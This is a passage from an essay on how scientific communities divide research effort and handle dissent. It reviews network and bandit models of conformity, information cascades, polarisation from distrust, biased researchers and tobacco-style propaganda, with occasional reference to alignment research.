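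Some of that gap may have had other causes. Volunteers who could learn from a partner also explored less when they were optimistic enough that exploring was the best choice whatever the partner did (68% against 90% in pairs), which the theory does not explain. The gap was significantly wider when waiting made sense, but only for pairs. Still, exploration fell by only about a third. Often one person explored alone while the others watched, and on average the volunteers who could share information earned more.

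Some evidence also suggests that working researchers explore more than the standard models assume. Zhuo (2025), in *Exploitation vs. Exploration in Research Labs*, compared several decision rules with the way real laboratories divided their trials between options. In every laboratory, a rule that gives a bonus to less-tried options matched best. It fitted better than the "greedy" rule that Zollman's agents follow, which always chooses whatever looks best. But a laboratory that explores among its own projects gets most of the benefit of what it learns, so it could explore well and still neglect an approach that would mainly benefit other laboratories.

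### Credit for working where few others do

Scientists compete for credit, which can give them a selfish reason to choose an unpopular approach. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argued in 1990 that a researcher who wants to be the one who succeeds may have a better chance with a less promising method if fewer people are working on it.

Suppose twenty researchers can choose between two methods, at most one of which can work. If n of them use the first method, their chance of success is 0.6n/(n + 2). If n use the second, it is 0.3n/(n + 2). If everyone uses the first, the community succeeds 55% of the time. But each researcher then has less than a 3% chance of being the one who succeeds, while the first person to switch to the second method would have a 10% chance. Others follow until fourteen are using the first method and six the second. Every researcher then has a 3.75% chance,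 and nobody gains by switching. The community's chance of success is now 75%. The best division, twelve and eight, would raise that by less than half a percentage point.

Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that the priority rule, under which whoever makes a discovery first gets all the credit, helps distribute scientists well among research programmes. Both arguments suggest that a community may benefit from its members' vanity. A forum post, *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, objects that scientists who cared only about truth would also spread out, because a neglected area offers them more to discover. That seems right for scientists who consider what their own work adds. Kitcher's contrast applies best to scientists who each work on whichever theory seems most likely to be true.

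Competition for credit spreads researchers across approaches they take seriously, but it doesn't bring them back to one that bad luck has discredited. If misleading results persuade the twenty researchers that the second method's ceiling is 5% instead of 30%, the first person to switch would expect a 1.7% chance of success, against 2.7% for staying. So nobody switches and finds out that the 5% figure is wrong.

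People also have to be able to recognise a success. A researcher who proves a theorem by an unfashionable method will get credit, because others can check the proof. In alignment, researchers disagree about what would count as success, so credit depends more on what colleagues think of the approach. Someone working on an unpopular approach could do good work and get little credit for it.

### Working on an approach without believing in it

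Carlos Santana, another philosopher of science, doubts that communities need stubborn believers. A scientist who defends a theory beyond what the evidence supports, in order to keep disagreement alive, has to mislead colleagues or deceive themselves, and Santana suspects that both can damage the community's research. He argues that communities can get at least part of the benefit of disagreement without this deception. Researchers already know more about work similar to their own, because they read papers by people they know and attend conferences with others in the same programme. They have therefore seen different evidence and can disagree honestly.

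This is a sparse network by another name, with the same drawbacks, but it does show that honest disagreement needn't involve dogmatism.

Santana also simulated agents that disagree on purpose, which he calls mules. A mule divides its credence in each theory by a logarithm of the number of researchers already working on that theory, and backs the theory with the highest score. A mule with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that has twenty researchers and 0.3 in one that has three would back the second. If the first theory then had thirteen researchers and the second had ten, the mule would switch to the first. Santana concludes that even if stubbornness is useful to science, the useful kind includes a willingness to change one's mind.

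Most bandit models can't show whether a dissenter has to believe in the unpopular approach, because their agents always test whatever they think is best. Justin, Šešelja and colleagues separated belief from testing in *The Mix Matters*. Their agents exchange opinions as well as data, and the simulations vary how agents respond to those opinions independently of how they choose what to test. Groups of three to twelve agents shared everything for 10,000 rounds. The two approaches had success rates of 0.501 and 0.5, and the agents started with moderately firm beliefs (α and β between 1 and 250).

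When agents always tested their favourite approach, those who averaged their estimates with their colleagues' did significantly worse than those who ignored others' opinions. Averaging gave everyone the same favourite, so a misleading early result could end all work on the better approach.

When each agent had a 0.5% chance per round of testing the other approach, agents who had averaged away their disagreements did as well as those who held firm. Surprisingly little exploration was enough because the attempts accumulate. At 1,000 attempts per agent per round, a group of ten that spends 0.5% of its effort on its less favoured approach tries it about 500,000 times over the whole simulation. That is nearly enough, on average, to make an undecided agent 99% sure in the simpler two-hypothesis model.

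In a third arrangement, agents did not deliberately explore, but they switched approaches only after the alternative had looked better for a set number of rounds. With a wait of ten rounds, holding firm to their opinions still had an advantage over averaging them. With a wait of fifty, groups of ten settled on the better approach 95.7% of the time if they held firm and 93.1% if they averaged. Longer waits narrowed the gap further.

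Justin and colleagues think some defences of scientific disagreement confuse these two kinds of persistence. For example, philosophers have argued that scientists should stand by their beliefs because doing so leads them to look for new evidence. But looking for evidence is an action, and a scientist can do it while suspending judgement.

Real people may find this harder than simulated ones. Few would spend years on something they expect to fail, and Kitcher himself doubted that scientists could believe one theory while pursuing another. Credit or a salary might motivate them enough. Alternatively, they could do what Barnett suggests in *Philosophy Without Belief* for philosophers with controversial views, who can reason about a question while setting aside the fact that capable people disagree with them. These philosophers can sincerely defend the view they reach, even if they would not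 believe it once they took the disagreement into account. A researcher could similarly judge an approach best on the technical arguments alone and work on it in good faith, while accepting that the majority is probably right.

### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

Psychology experiments seem at first to favour sincere dissenters over devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against the majority. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate. People exposed to the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than people exposed to any of the three. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

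Groups often look for information that supports what they already favour. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found that real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate procedure.

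In these studies, dissent helped even when the dissenters were wrong. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, with the information divided so that nobody could identify the best candidate alone. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that began with a disagreement chose the best one more often, even when no member had favoured that candidate at first, and more often still when one had. Disagreement made the groups discuss the case more intensively, which helped them combine their information.

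These experiments studied discussion in groups where the information they needed already existed. A devil's advocate failed when listeners did not take the objections seriously enough to think again. A researcher who tests an abandoned approach instead produces new evidence, and seven successes in ten attempts are the same evidence whether the researcher expected three or nine. An organisation that wants its members to rethink their assumptions therefore has reason to look for people who really disagree, but it could get data on an approach its members have dropped by assigning the work to somebody with an open mind.

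Researchers' belief in an approach could still affect how well they test it. New methods often fail at first for uninteresting reasons, and a researcher with no faith in a method might accept an early failure that a believer would have traced to a bug. None of these experiments measured this effect, and the simulations leave it out because a simulated agent's attempts succeed at the same rate whatever it believes. The possibility is a reason to let people who find an approach promising do most of the testing, where such people exist.

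In these models, persistent testing protects a community from lock-in, and stubborn belief helps only as long as it keeps someone testing. This is not a reason to want researchers whom no evidence could persuade. An agent with a credence of exactly 1 in an approach will never change its mind under Bayes' rule. It may still help its colleagues if it reports its results honestly, but it will go on testing a bad approach long after they have learned what they needed to know. If many agents are like this, the community stays divided even when the answer is clear. A researcher who doubts the approach but keeps testing it provides the same evidence and can stop when the question is settled.

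## Pressure to agree with colleagues

In the models so far, nothing stops agents who believe in an unpopular approach from working on it. Real researchers also care what their colleagues are doing. They may work on the popular approach while privately thinking another is better, because they want a job or a publication or don't want to seem odd. Conformity in this sense is a preference for acting as one's colleagues do, apart from any evidence their actions provide.

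### Knowing better and going along

In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor add this preference to Zollman's bandit model. Agents still choose between A and the better approach B and share all their data with their neighbours, but the payoff an agent expects from A is now

k(a − b) + the estimated success rate of A,

where a is the number of neighbours who worked on A in the last round and b is the number who worked on B. For B, the payoff is k(b − a) plus the estimated success rate of B. The parameter k sets how much agents care about fitting in.

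Suppose an agent has five neighbours, four working on A and one on B, and has learned from everyone's data that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 55%. If k is 0.1, the agent expects 0.1 × (4 − 1) + 0.50 = 0.80 from A and 0.1 × (1 − 4) + 0.55 = 0.25 from B, so it works on A even though it knows B is better. If the neighbour working on B conforms too, the agent gets no more evidence about B.

An agent in the minority works on B only if B's estimated advantage is more than 2k times the number by which A's supporters outnumber B's among its neighbours. At k = 0.1, B must seem more than 20 percentage points better for each extra neighbour who supports A, which is strong pressure. Much weaker pressure can still keep a unanimous group from switching. In a group of ten who all see one another, an agent who knows that B is five percentage points better will still choose A if the other nine do and k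 is above about 0.003.

Weatherall and O'Connor simulated ten agents on random networks, with a success rate of 0.55 for B and five attempts per agent per round. With no conformity, 96% of runs ended with everyone believing in B and working on it. With conformity at k = 0.1, all the agents worked on B in 55% of runs and on A in 44%, and the community stayed split in the remaining 1%.

The two authors explain the decline by considering agents who care only about matching one another. Such a group is equally likely to settle on either approach, so raising k moves the community from learning towards choosing at random. To test this, they gave agents more options, one with a success rate of 55% and the others with 50%. At k = 0.5, groups with three, four and five options settled on the best one in 34%, 25% and 19% of runs, about as often as random choice would. Without conformity, groups found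 the best of five options in more than 88% of runs.

Conformity did less harm when B was much better than A, partly because a large enough difference in success outweighs the wish to fit in. This helps little in a field where researchers struggle to tell which option is better.

### Agreement that hides disagreement

At k = 0.1, all agents worked on the same approach in 99% of runs, but they all believed in it in only about 16% of runs. So about five in six of the communities that looked unanimous contained at least one agent who privately disagreed. Weatherall and O'Connor compare such agents to Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician. In Turkey he had overseen the variolation of a patient's son, who was deliberately given a mild infection to protect him against smallpox. Maitland knew it worked, but back in England he hesitated to perform it in front of his colleagues.

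In some runs the private dissenters were wrong. Everyone worked on B, the better approach, but a few agents preferred A and stayed on B only because of conformity. Whether the dissenters are right or wrong, someone who counted only what people worked on would overestimate how much they agreed, as an outsider might have done with Paul Christiano at OpenAI.

Hidden disagreement also makes it harder for researchers to change one another's minds. In Hallgren and colleagues' simulations, the oxygen theory spread when agents told one another which theory they favoured, including when only four of the 24 agents could observe all the evidence. Researchers who hide their real opinions withhold this information from their colleagues.

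### Who feels the pressure

With ten agents and k at 0.1, everyone ended up working on B in 87% of runs in a ring but only 57% in a wheel, which has a central hub. If one of an agent's two neighbours in the ring works on A and the other on B, the pressures cancel and the agent follows the evidence. Two adjacent agents who both favour B can therefore stay on it, and the next agent along, who sees their data, can switch to B too. If ten agents choose their first approach at random, at least two adjacent agents start on B 88% of the time. This is close to the simulated 87%, but the match may be partly luck, since agents with extreme starting opinions can also resist the pressure alone.

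In a wheel of ten agents, each agent on the rim has three neighbours and the hub has nine, so nobody faces an even split. An agent whose neighbours mostly work on A switches to B only if it looks more than 20 points better. Weatherall and O'Connor emphasise the hub, which has the most influence and is also under the most pressure. They note that real leaders can have influence without the same pressure to conform. Princess Caroline's rank gave her this kind of influence, and variolation spread among the English nobility after she had her daughters treated.

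Tightly knit subgroups can also stay polarised. Weatherall and O'Connor joined two such groups by a single link, and when k was large enough, one group kept working on A and the other on B in 25 to 50% of runs. The agent on the A side of the link saw the other group's data and learned that B was better, but kept working on A because everyone else nearby did.

Sparse networks don't always help, either. Centola (2005) simulated agents deciding whether to obey and enforce a norm that a few fanatics supported and the vast majority opposed. Enforcement could not spread in a fully connected network. When agents saw only their immediate neighbours, the norm could take hold locally and then spread. So the best network under pressure to conform seems to depend on whether people only imitate their neighbours or also punish them for deviating.

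### Whether the truth wins in the end

Mohseni and Williams (2019) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*. Their agents take turns publicly declaring which of two claims is true. An agent's payoff for declaring a claim is wP + (1 − w)N, where P is its credence in that claim, N is the share of its neighbours who have declared the same claim, and w is the weight it puts on the truth. An agent with w = 0.5 never contradicts unanimous neighbours, however sure it is that they are wrong. An agent with w = 0.6 contradicts them only if its credence in the other claim is above 0.83. If the neighbours are evenly divided, either agent declares the claim it thinks more likely.

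Mohseni and Williams prove that such a community will, with probability one, eventually believe the truth and declare it, whatever its network. The crucial difference from Weatherall and O'Connor's model is that Mohseni and Williams's agents receive new private evidence whenever their turn comes, regardless of what anyone has declared. Weatherall and O'Connor's agents get evidence about B only if someone works on B, so conformity can cut off that evidence.

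A variant of Weatherall and O'Connor's model supports this explanation. They let agents sometimes ignore their colleagues and work on the approach they believed in. When agents did this rarely, little changed, but as they did it more often, evidence about both approaches kept arriving and communities became more likely to reach accurate beliefs.

The proof also needs some agents who care almost entirely about the truth. Without them, people could know the truth and still not act on it, as Weatherall and O'Connor's conforming subgroups sometimes do. It further assumes no limit to how strong a single piece of evidence can be. A researcher who can study an unpopular approach alone, with pencil and paper, is somewhat like Mohseni and Williams's agents, while one who needs a team and a grant is closer to Weatherall and O'Connor's.

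Even a community that is certain to reach the truth eventually may take a long time to do so. In simulations of 100 turns, Mohseni and Williams found that the ring did best and the star, in which everyone is linked only to a central agent, did worst. Colleagues learn little from a declaration that agrees with unanimous neighbours, because a conformist would make it anyway. They learn most from a declaration against unanimous neighbours, since only someone with strong evidence and little concern for conformity would make it. But such declarations are rare, so on average the most informative agents are those whose neighbours are evenly divided.

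### What one ally changes

The best-known evidence that people conform comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Asch asked groups of students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one of the students in each group were working for him and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People judging the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. The 123 real subjects went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

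Errors rose with the size of the majority, from 3.6% with one opponent to 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, then stayed roughly level up to 15. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. When one other person gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. A dissenter whose answer was even further from the truth than the majority's also cut errors, to 9%. When the ally joined the majority after six trials, subjects then gave in about as often as if they had never had an ally. Errors rose less if the ally left the room instead.

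These results suggest that Weatherall and O'Connor's formula overstates the pressure in large groups that contain an open dissenter. In the formula, pressure depends on the difference in size between the two sides. If one of seven opponents changes sides, the difference falls from seven to five, a 29% drop, but Asch's subjects made about 75% fewer errors with one person on their side. The formula also makes a majority of 15 five times as powerful as a majority of three, while Asch found almost no difference. Besides adding data, a public dissenter may therefore make it easier for others to say what they think by breaking the unanimity, even if the dissenter is wrong.

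Later experiments have mostly confirmed the basic result. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with students in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. When they asked about political opinions instead of line lengths, the conformity rate was 38%. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, with an average error rate of 25%. Baron and colleagues found that payment roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. Their study had only 90 participants, but it suggests that higher stakes may not keep researchers from conforming on hard questions.

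*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) objects that accounts of Asch's work often leave out that about two thirds of the answers were independent of the majority. It adds that some subjects may have been unsure of the answer and taken the majority's view as information. Asch's interviews partly support this. Some subjects quickly decided they must be wrong, but others suspected the majority was mistaken and followed it anyway.

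### Copying without any pressure

People who treat the majority's view as evidence can all end up copying one another, even if nobody minds standing out. Economists call this an information cascade. In Zollman's example, people each draw three marbles in private from a bag of red and blue ones, then take turns announcing which colour they think is more common. Each person is rewarded only for being right.

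Suppose the first three people say "red" and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds. Together with the fourth person's draw, that makes either three of each colour or four reds and two blues, so the evidence already favours red. The second person might have drawn mostly blue and said "red" for the same reason, so the second announcement adds only a little evidence, and the third adds almost none. The fourth person sensibly says "red", and so does everyone afterwards. The bag could still contain more blue marbles than red, and the later draws might show it if anybody revealed them.

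Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, calculate how much a group loses this way. In their simplest model, each person gets one private signal that is right with probability p and sees only what earlier people chose. The chance that a cascade settles on the right choice is p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)). With p at 0.6, this is 63%, only three percentage points better than one person deciding alone. If 101 people could see all of one another's signals, the majority signal would be right about 98% of the time.

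In theory, cascades are also fragile. People join one as soon as the choices they have seen slightly outweigh their own information, so a single new public signal can be enough to break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity backed by penalties, which is much harder to break. Publishing the data behind each choice would prevent a cascade, but it wouldn't stop Weatherall and O'Connor's agents from conforming, because they already see their neighbours' data.

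A respected colleague can start a cascade alone. If the first person to choose is known to have slightly better information than the others, everyone else defers, and the group relies on one person's evidence. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces this risk.

The laboratory experiments in Zollman's survey largely confirm that groups waste information in this way. Some volunteers follow their own draw when in theory they should copy, which gives later volunteers new information. Others treat late announcements as new evidence when they are only copies, which makes the cascade worse. In one experiment, volunteers didn't always break the cascade even when their private signal was strong enough to justify it.

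### When following the majority helps

Copying can also make people more accurate, if those they copy formed their opinions independently. Zollman modelled this in *Social structure and the effects of conformity* (2010). Each agent forms an opinion from private evidence, then repeatedly adopts the opinion most of its neighbours hold. Suppose eleven people are each right 70% of the time, independently. If they all hear one another and adopt the majority view, they are right 92% of the time. If they sit in a ring and each adopts the majority view among three opinions, their own and their two neighbours', each is right 78% of the time after the first round, so more connections help in this example.

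Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. The result depends on that independence. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes work showing that when voters rely on a few imperfect sources, adding voters cannot make the group more reliable than those sources. If a hundred researchers have all formed their opinion from the same misleading experiment, their agreement should not count as a hundred independent judgments.

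Weatherall and O'Connor reply that conformity helps in Zollman's model because the agents gather no further evidence and share only opinions, so they have no other way to combine what they know. Most of the benefit disappears when researchers can share data and keep collecting more. Conformity still sometimes helped in Weatherall and O'Connor's own simulations. In a ring network, it could cut the time the community took to adopt B by a quarter or more, with little loss of accuracy. In a complete network whose agents sometimes acted on their own beliefs, strong conformity slowed agreement and kept some agents testing the minority approach for longer.

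Conformity is most useful when researchers cannot check one another's evidence, as in a specialised field, and when enough of them make up their own minds. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, calculate how many might be enough. In their model, most people keep copying someone chosen at random, while a few never change their answer. If two of those few hold the right answer and one holds the wrong one, the majority of a very large group is right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for someone who copies one of the three at random. With twenty holding the right answer and ten the wrong one, the ratio is the same, but the majority is right 97% of the time. With ten right and twenty wrong, the majority is right only 3% of the time.

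## Ignoring, distrusting and excluding dissenters

A dissenter who resists pressure to conform and collects good data can still have no effect, because colleagues decide how much to believe the results. The trust weight is the share of a dissenter's results that colleagues count, from 0 if they ignore them to 1 if they count them in full. Colleagues marginalise dissenters when they give their work less trust, attention or funding but let them stay in the field. They exclude dissenters when they shut them out of the field's journals, conferences, jobs or grants.

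Either policy might speed up research if the dissenters are wasting everyone's time, but might lock in an error if they are right. In the models, the outcome depends largely on whether the dissenters' data are sound and whether the trust weight falls to zero.

### Distrusting people for their opinions

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, simulate researchers who trust colleagues less the more they disagree with them. The agents face the usual choice between A and the better approach B, and everyone sees everyone's results. But when a colleague reports a result E, an agent whose credence differs from the colleague's by d gives E only the probability

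1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E)),

where P(E) is how likely the agent thought E was beforehand and m sets how quickly distrust grows with disagreement. The agent then averages the credence it would have if E had happened and the one it would have if E had not, weighted by this probability. With a little algebra this becomes

new credence = t × (credence after accepting E in full) + (1 − t) × (old credence),

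where t is 1 − d × m, or zero if that is negative. So t is the trust weight.

Suppose m is 2, and B succeeds 60% of the time if it is better than A and 40% if it is worse. A researcher with a credence of 0.6 in B gets seven successes in ten attempts and moves to 0.88. A colleague at 0.3 gives this result a trust weight of 0.4 and moves to 0.45. Another at 0.2 gives it a weight of 0.2 and moves to 0.27. If they had accepted the result in full, they would have reached 0.68 and 0.56, and both would have started working on B. Both have moved towards the truth, but they now disagree with the first researcher more than before. The gap between 0.27 and 0.88 is so wide that the most doubtful of the three will ignore the first researcher's next result completely.

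O'Connor and Weatherall ran this model with 2 to 20 agents and values of m from 0 to 3. When m was 1, every community eventually agreed, but took two or three times as long on average as one with full trust. Stable polarisation appeared only when m was above 1. One subgroup became almost certain of B, and the rest kept working on A and ignored the first subgroup's data. Once B's supporters reach a credence of 0.99 in B, they can influence only people whose credence is above 0.99 − 1/m. The cutoff is 0.08 at m = 1.1, 0.32 at m = 1.5 and 0.49 at m = 2. At m = 2, they can no longer influence almost anyone who still prefers A.

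Across all their settings, 40% of runs ended in agreement on B, 10% in agreement on A and 50% in polarisation. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these figures too seriously, because they depend on the settings chosen. The finding that greater distrust left more agents with false beliefs is more reliable. Other formulas gave similar results as long as agents completely ignored colleagues beyond some level of disagreement. When agents instead treated a distrusted colleague's result as evidence for the opposite conclusion, usually even more of them ended up wrong.

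Unlike in a locked-in community, some people here work on B and publish what they find, but the others don't believe them. O'Connor and Weatherall (2019), in *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science*, point out that new connections won't help unless people have some reason to trust those they are connected to.

In these simulations every agent collects data equally well, and they disagree only because they started with different opinions and had different luck. An agent that discounts a colleague for favouring B is therefore using its opinion on the disputed question to decide which evidence to accept. The rule still looks sensible to a researcher, because nobody can check every result and a researcher's own beliefs are the most obvious guide to whether a colleague judges evidence well. Most scientists ignore people they consider quacks, usually with good reason.

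*Scientific Polarization* uses the example of the dispute among doctors over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Most physicians think it can't, and cite controlled trials that found no benefit from longer treatment. Doctors on both sides seem to want to help their patients and can read the same studies, but each side suspects the other of incompetence or financial motives. The paper's model shows that distrust alone could keep such a dispute going, but not that it is the main cause of this one.

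O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence. This could work in their model because agents trust each other less the further apart their beliefs are. At m = 1.5, a doubter with credence 0.2 ignores a supporter at 0.99 but gives a reviewer at 0.5 a trust weight of 0.55. It would be harder to find a neutral reviewer for people who disagree about many things. In *Epistemic Factionalization* (2020), agents base their trust on agreement about several topics, and their beliefs on those topics become strongly correlated. A researcher with an unpopular opinion on one question could then lose colleagues' trust on another.

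### Distrust between groups

Moderate distrust can help when it doesn't depend on opinions. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) contrasts the polarisation model with one by Fazelpour and Steel, in which two social groups distrust each other's data. Agents count results from their own group in full and multiply the other group's results by a fixed weight w. Their starting opinions are unrelated to their group.

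In complete networks, moderately distrustful communities agreed on the better approach more often than communities with full trust. Communities with almost no trust between groups (w = 0.005) did worst. Moderate distrust helped most when the groups were about the same size. It made little difference in rings and wheels, where agents already hear from fewer others. Strong distrust was very harmful in those networks.

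Moderate distrust acts much like a sparser network because it reduces the effect of unlucky results. In the earlier example of six researchers, three successes in ten lowered one researcher's credence in B from 0.62 to 0.42. If that researcher had counted the result at half weight, their credence would have fallen only to 0.52, and they would have kept working on B.

This kind of distrust probably does less damage for two reasons. Each group contains both supporters and doubters of B, so everyone fully trusts some people who disagree with them. And w stays the same as opinions diverge, so disagreement doesn't increase distrust. Neither would be true if the groups were a majority and its dissenters. The result also doesn't justify encouraging distrust between social groups, which would be unfair to their members and could drive some of them out. Stricter standards for abandoning an approach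 give similar protection.

### When a majority ignores a minority

Distrust is often one-sided. In *Those Who Know Better* (2023), Jingyi Wu simulated a dominant group that ignores outsiders' results and a second group that uses everyone's. The second group represents people such as women and people of colour, whose colleagues often disregard what they say. As in Fazelpour and Steel's model, group membership is unrelated to opinion or ability.

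The ignored group learned the truth more often than the dominant group at every setting, and did so faster. Except on easy problems, it also learned the truth more often than a community in which everyone listened to everyone. The dominant group and the community as a whole did worse than when everyone listened to everyone, and took longer to reach the truth. Some communities polarised, always with the ignored group right and the dominant group wrong.

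The ignored group benefits because the dominant group learns more slowly. If early tests of B go badly, the dominant group sees fewer of them and takes longer to give up on B. Its later results can then persuade the ignored group to return to B. Having more data than the dominant group is only part of the explanation, since agents in a fully sharing community have just as much.

The dominant group behaves like a smaller community working alone. The ceiling on lock-in calculated earlier, 1/(N − 1) for N researchers, is 6% for 18 who share everything. It rises to 9% for a dominant group of 12 that ignores the other six, and to 20% for a dominant group of six that ignores the other 12.

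Ignoring people *because* they dissent is much riskier, since it removes the strongest supporters of the unpopular approach. If a community of 20 ignores four members at random, the average ceiling on the risk of lock-in among the other 16 rises from about 5% to 7%. If it instead ignores the four who believe most strongly in B, the ceiling rises to 33%. The actual risk may be well below these ceilings, but the comparison shows why Wu's results probably understate the danger of ignoring people for their opinions.

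Wu also tried partial discounting, with trust weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Polarisation disappeared, because even heavily discounted evidence eventually changes minds. The whole community was about as accurate as one with full sharing, and sometimes slightly more so, but it took longer to reach the truth. Discounting honest colleagues didn't save time in O'Connor and Weatherall's model either.

B is always the better approach in these simulations, so they leave out cases where the dissenters are wrong. Ignoring honest data probably wouldn't save time in those cases either. If B were worse than A, honest tests would usually show it, and would help persuade B's remaining supporters. A community could save money by funding fewer of those tests and still believe the results of the ones that people run.

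### Dissenters with biased data

Some dissenters don't produce honest data. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2015) simulated an "intransigently biased agent", which never changes its mind and whose tests make the worse approach look better than it is. O'Connor and Weatherall report that such an agent tends to make the rest of the community's beliefs less accurate.

One such source can matter even when honest researchers outnumber it. Suppose B succeeds 55% of the time, the alternative hypothesis is that it succeeds 45% of the time, and a biased laboratory always gets a 45% success rate. Each of the laboratory's attempts then counts against B, on average, as much as an honest attempt counts in B's favour. Nine honest researchers working on B would easily outweigh the laboratory. But honest researchers who lose faith in B stop testing it while the laboratory continues, and once only one honest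 researcher is left, the two cancel out on average.

Holman and Bruner then let agents adjust how much they trusted each source. If a colleague's results were too unlikely given an agent's own beliefs, the agent gave that colleague less weight. This considerably reduced the harm. Close connections between honest scientists also helped, because they gave those scientists more good data to set against the bad, so the usual advantage of sparse networks did not apply.

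Their remedy relies on the community starting with roughly correct beliefs. A majority that is wrong about B will find a correct dissenter's results suspicious. Someone who is sure that B succeeds only 45% of the time would give 55 or more successes in 100 attempts a probability of about 3%, and an ordinary statistical test would reject such data as inconsistent with that belief. A larger honest study would look even more suspicious. Holman and Bruner found that some scientists came to trust the biased agent because its data had already shaped what they considered plausible.

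O'Connor and Weatherall propose instead comparing sources with one another and distrusting those whose results persistently differ from most others'. This is fairer to dissenters, since honest people who test the same thing should get similar results whatever they believe. But it can take a lot of data. Even when the correct success rate is known, noticing that a source's rate is off by d takes roughly 1/d² attempts from that source, which is 100 for a bias of ten percentage points and 250,000 for a bias of 0.2 points. If only one team works on an approach, someone else has to repeat its experiments before there is anything to compare.

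Researchers could also rely on track records. O'Connor and Weatherall describe a model by Barrett, Mohseni and Skyrms in which agents learned whom to consult from how well earlier consultations had turned out. The whole group often ended up doing very well. But people can learn this way only if they find out reasonably soon who was right.

Honest people can produce biased data too. From the late 1970s, medical researchers tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, who had proposed the idea, wanted to test whether the drugs reduced deaths. Other researchers tested only whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, and O'Connor and Weatherall recount that drug companies funded only these researchers. The drugs did make heartbeats more regular, and doctors prescribed them widely. A large trial in the late 1980s showed that they increased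 deaths, and by one estimate they may have killed more than 100,000 people.

Holman and Bruner modelled this process in 2017. In their model, industry funds scientists whose methods happen to favour its product, without corrupting any of them. Those scientists then publish more and train more students, until their results dominate the field. The biased data in this case came from the better-funded side, so a field that trusted its majority would have been misled.

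### Doubt without new data

People can also obstruct a consensus without producing evidence. In 1954 an American tobacco industry committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking, much of it by independent scientists. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this tactic by adding two kinds of agent to the usual simulation. Policy makers start out doubtful about B and learn from some of the scientists, but run no tests of their own. A propagandist reads everything the scientists publish and shows the policy makers only the results that make B look bad.

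Every result in the model is genuine, and the propagandist doesn't influence the scientists. In many settings, the scientists correctly agreed on B while the policy makers became almost certain of A.

Suppose all the scientists are testing B, which succeeds 55% of the time, in studies of ten attempts each. The average study has one more success than failure, but about 26% of studies have more failures than successes. A propagandist who passes on all of these supplies an average of 0.79 more failures than successes for every study the scientists carry out. A policy maker who hears directly from fewer than 79% of the scientists therefore receives, on average, more evidence against B than for it. If each study had 100 attempts, fewer would have more failures than successes, and hearing from about 8% of the scientists would be enough to offset the propagandist's evidence.

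In the simulations, too, policy makers were harder to mislead when they consulted more scientists, when B's advantage was larger, and when studies were bigger. Adding scientists to the field often didn't help if each policy maker still listened to the same number, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. The tactic worked partly because policy makers heard some results twice, but it still had a weaker effect when Weatherall and colleagues prevented this.

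In a second version, the propagandist ran its own honest experiments and published only the results unfavourable to B. This worked best when each experiment was as small as possible. If B succeeds 55% of the time, a single study of 1,000 attempts has less than one chance in a thousand of favouring A. If the propagandist instead ran 1,000 studies of one attempt each, about 450 would fail, and publishing only those would make B appear never to succeed.

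These models show a drawback of persistent dissent that Zollman's leaves out. A long debate gives scientists more time to find the better approach, but it also gives a propagandist who is winning more time to mislead everyone else. In that case, policy makers do better if the scientists agree quickly. Journalists can unintentionally have a similar but milder effect. When a simulated journalist reported one result for each side in every round, policy makers took longer to accept B. Wu and O'Connor add that companies can exploit real scientific disagreement, as tobacco companies did when they funded research on asbestos to cast doubt on smoking as a main cause of lung disease.

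But the propagandist in these simulations misleads only outsiders. Scientists who already have all the data aren't misled when someone repeats part of it, as long as they don't count it twice. So the case for suppressing debate among researchers is weaker than the tobacco example might suggest. Larger studies and summaries of all the evidence would make propaganda less effective without silencing anyone.

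### Who decides which dissent is harmful

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can reliably identify harmful dissent. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015, with climate science in mind, that some dissent slows research by forcing scientists to answer endless unhelpful objections, and that it can intimidate them into avoiding a topic or understating their conclusions.

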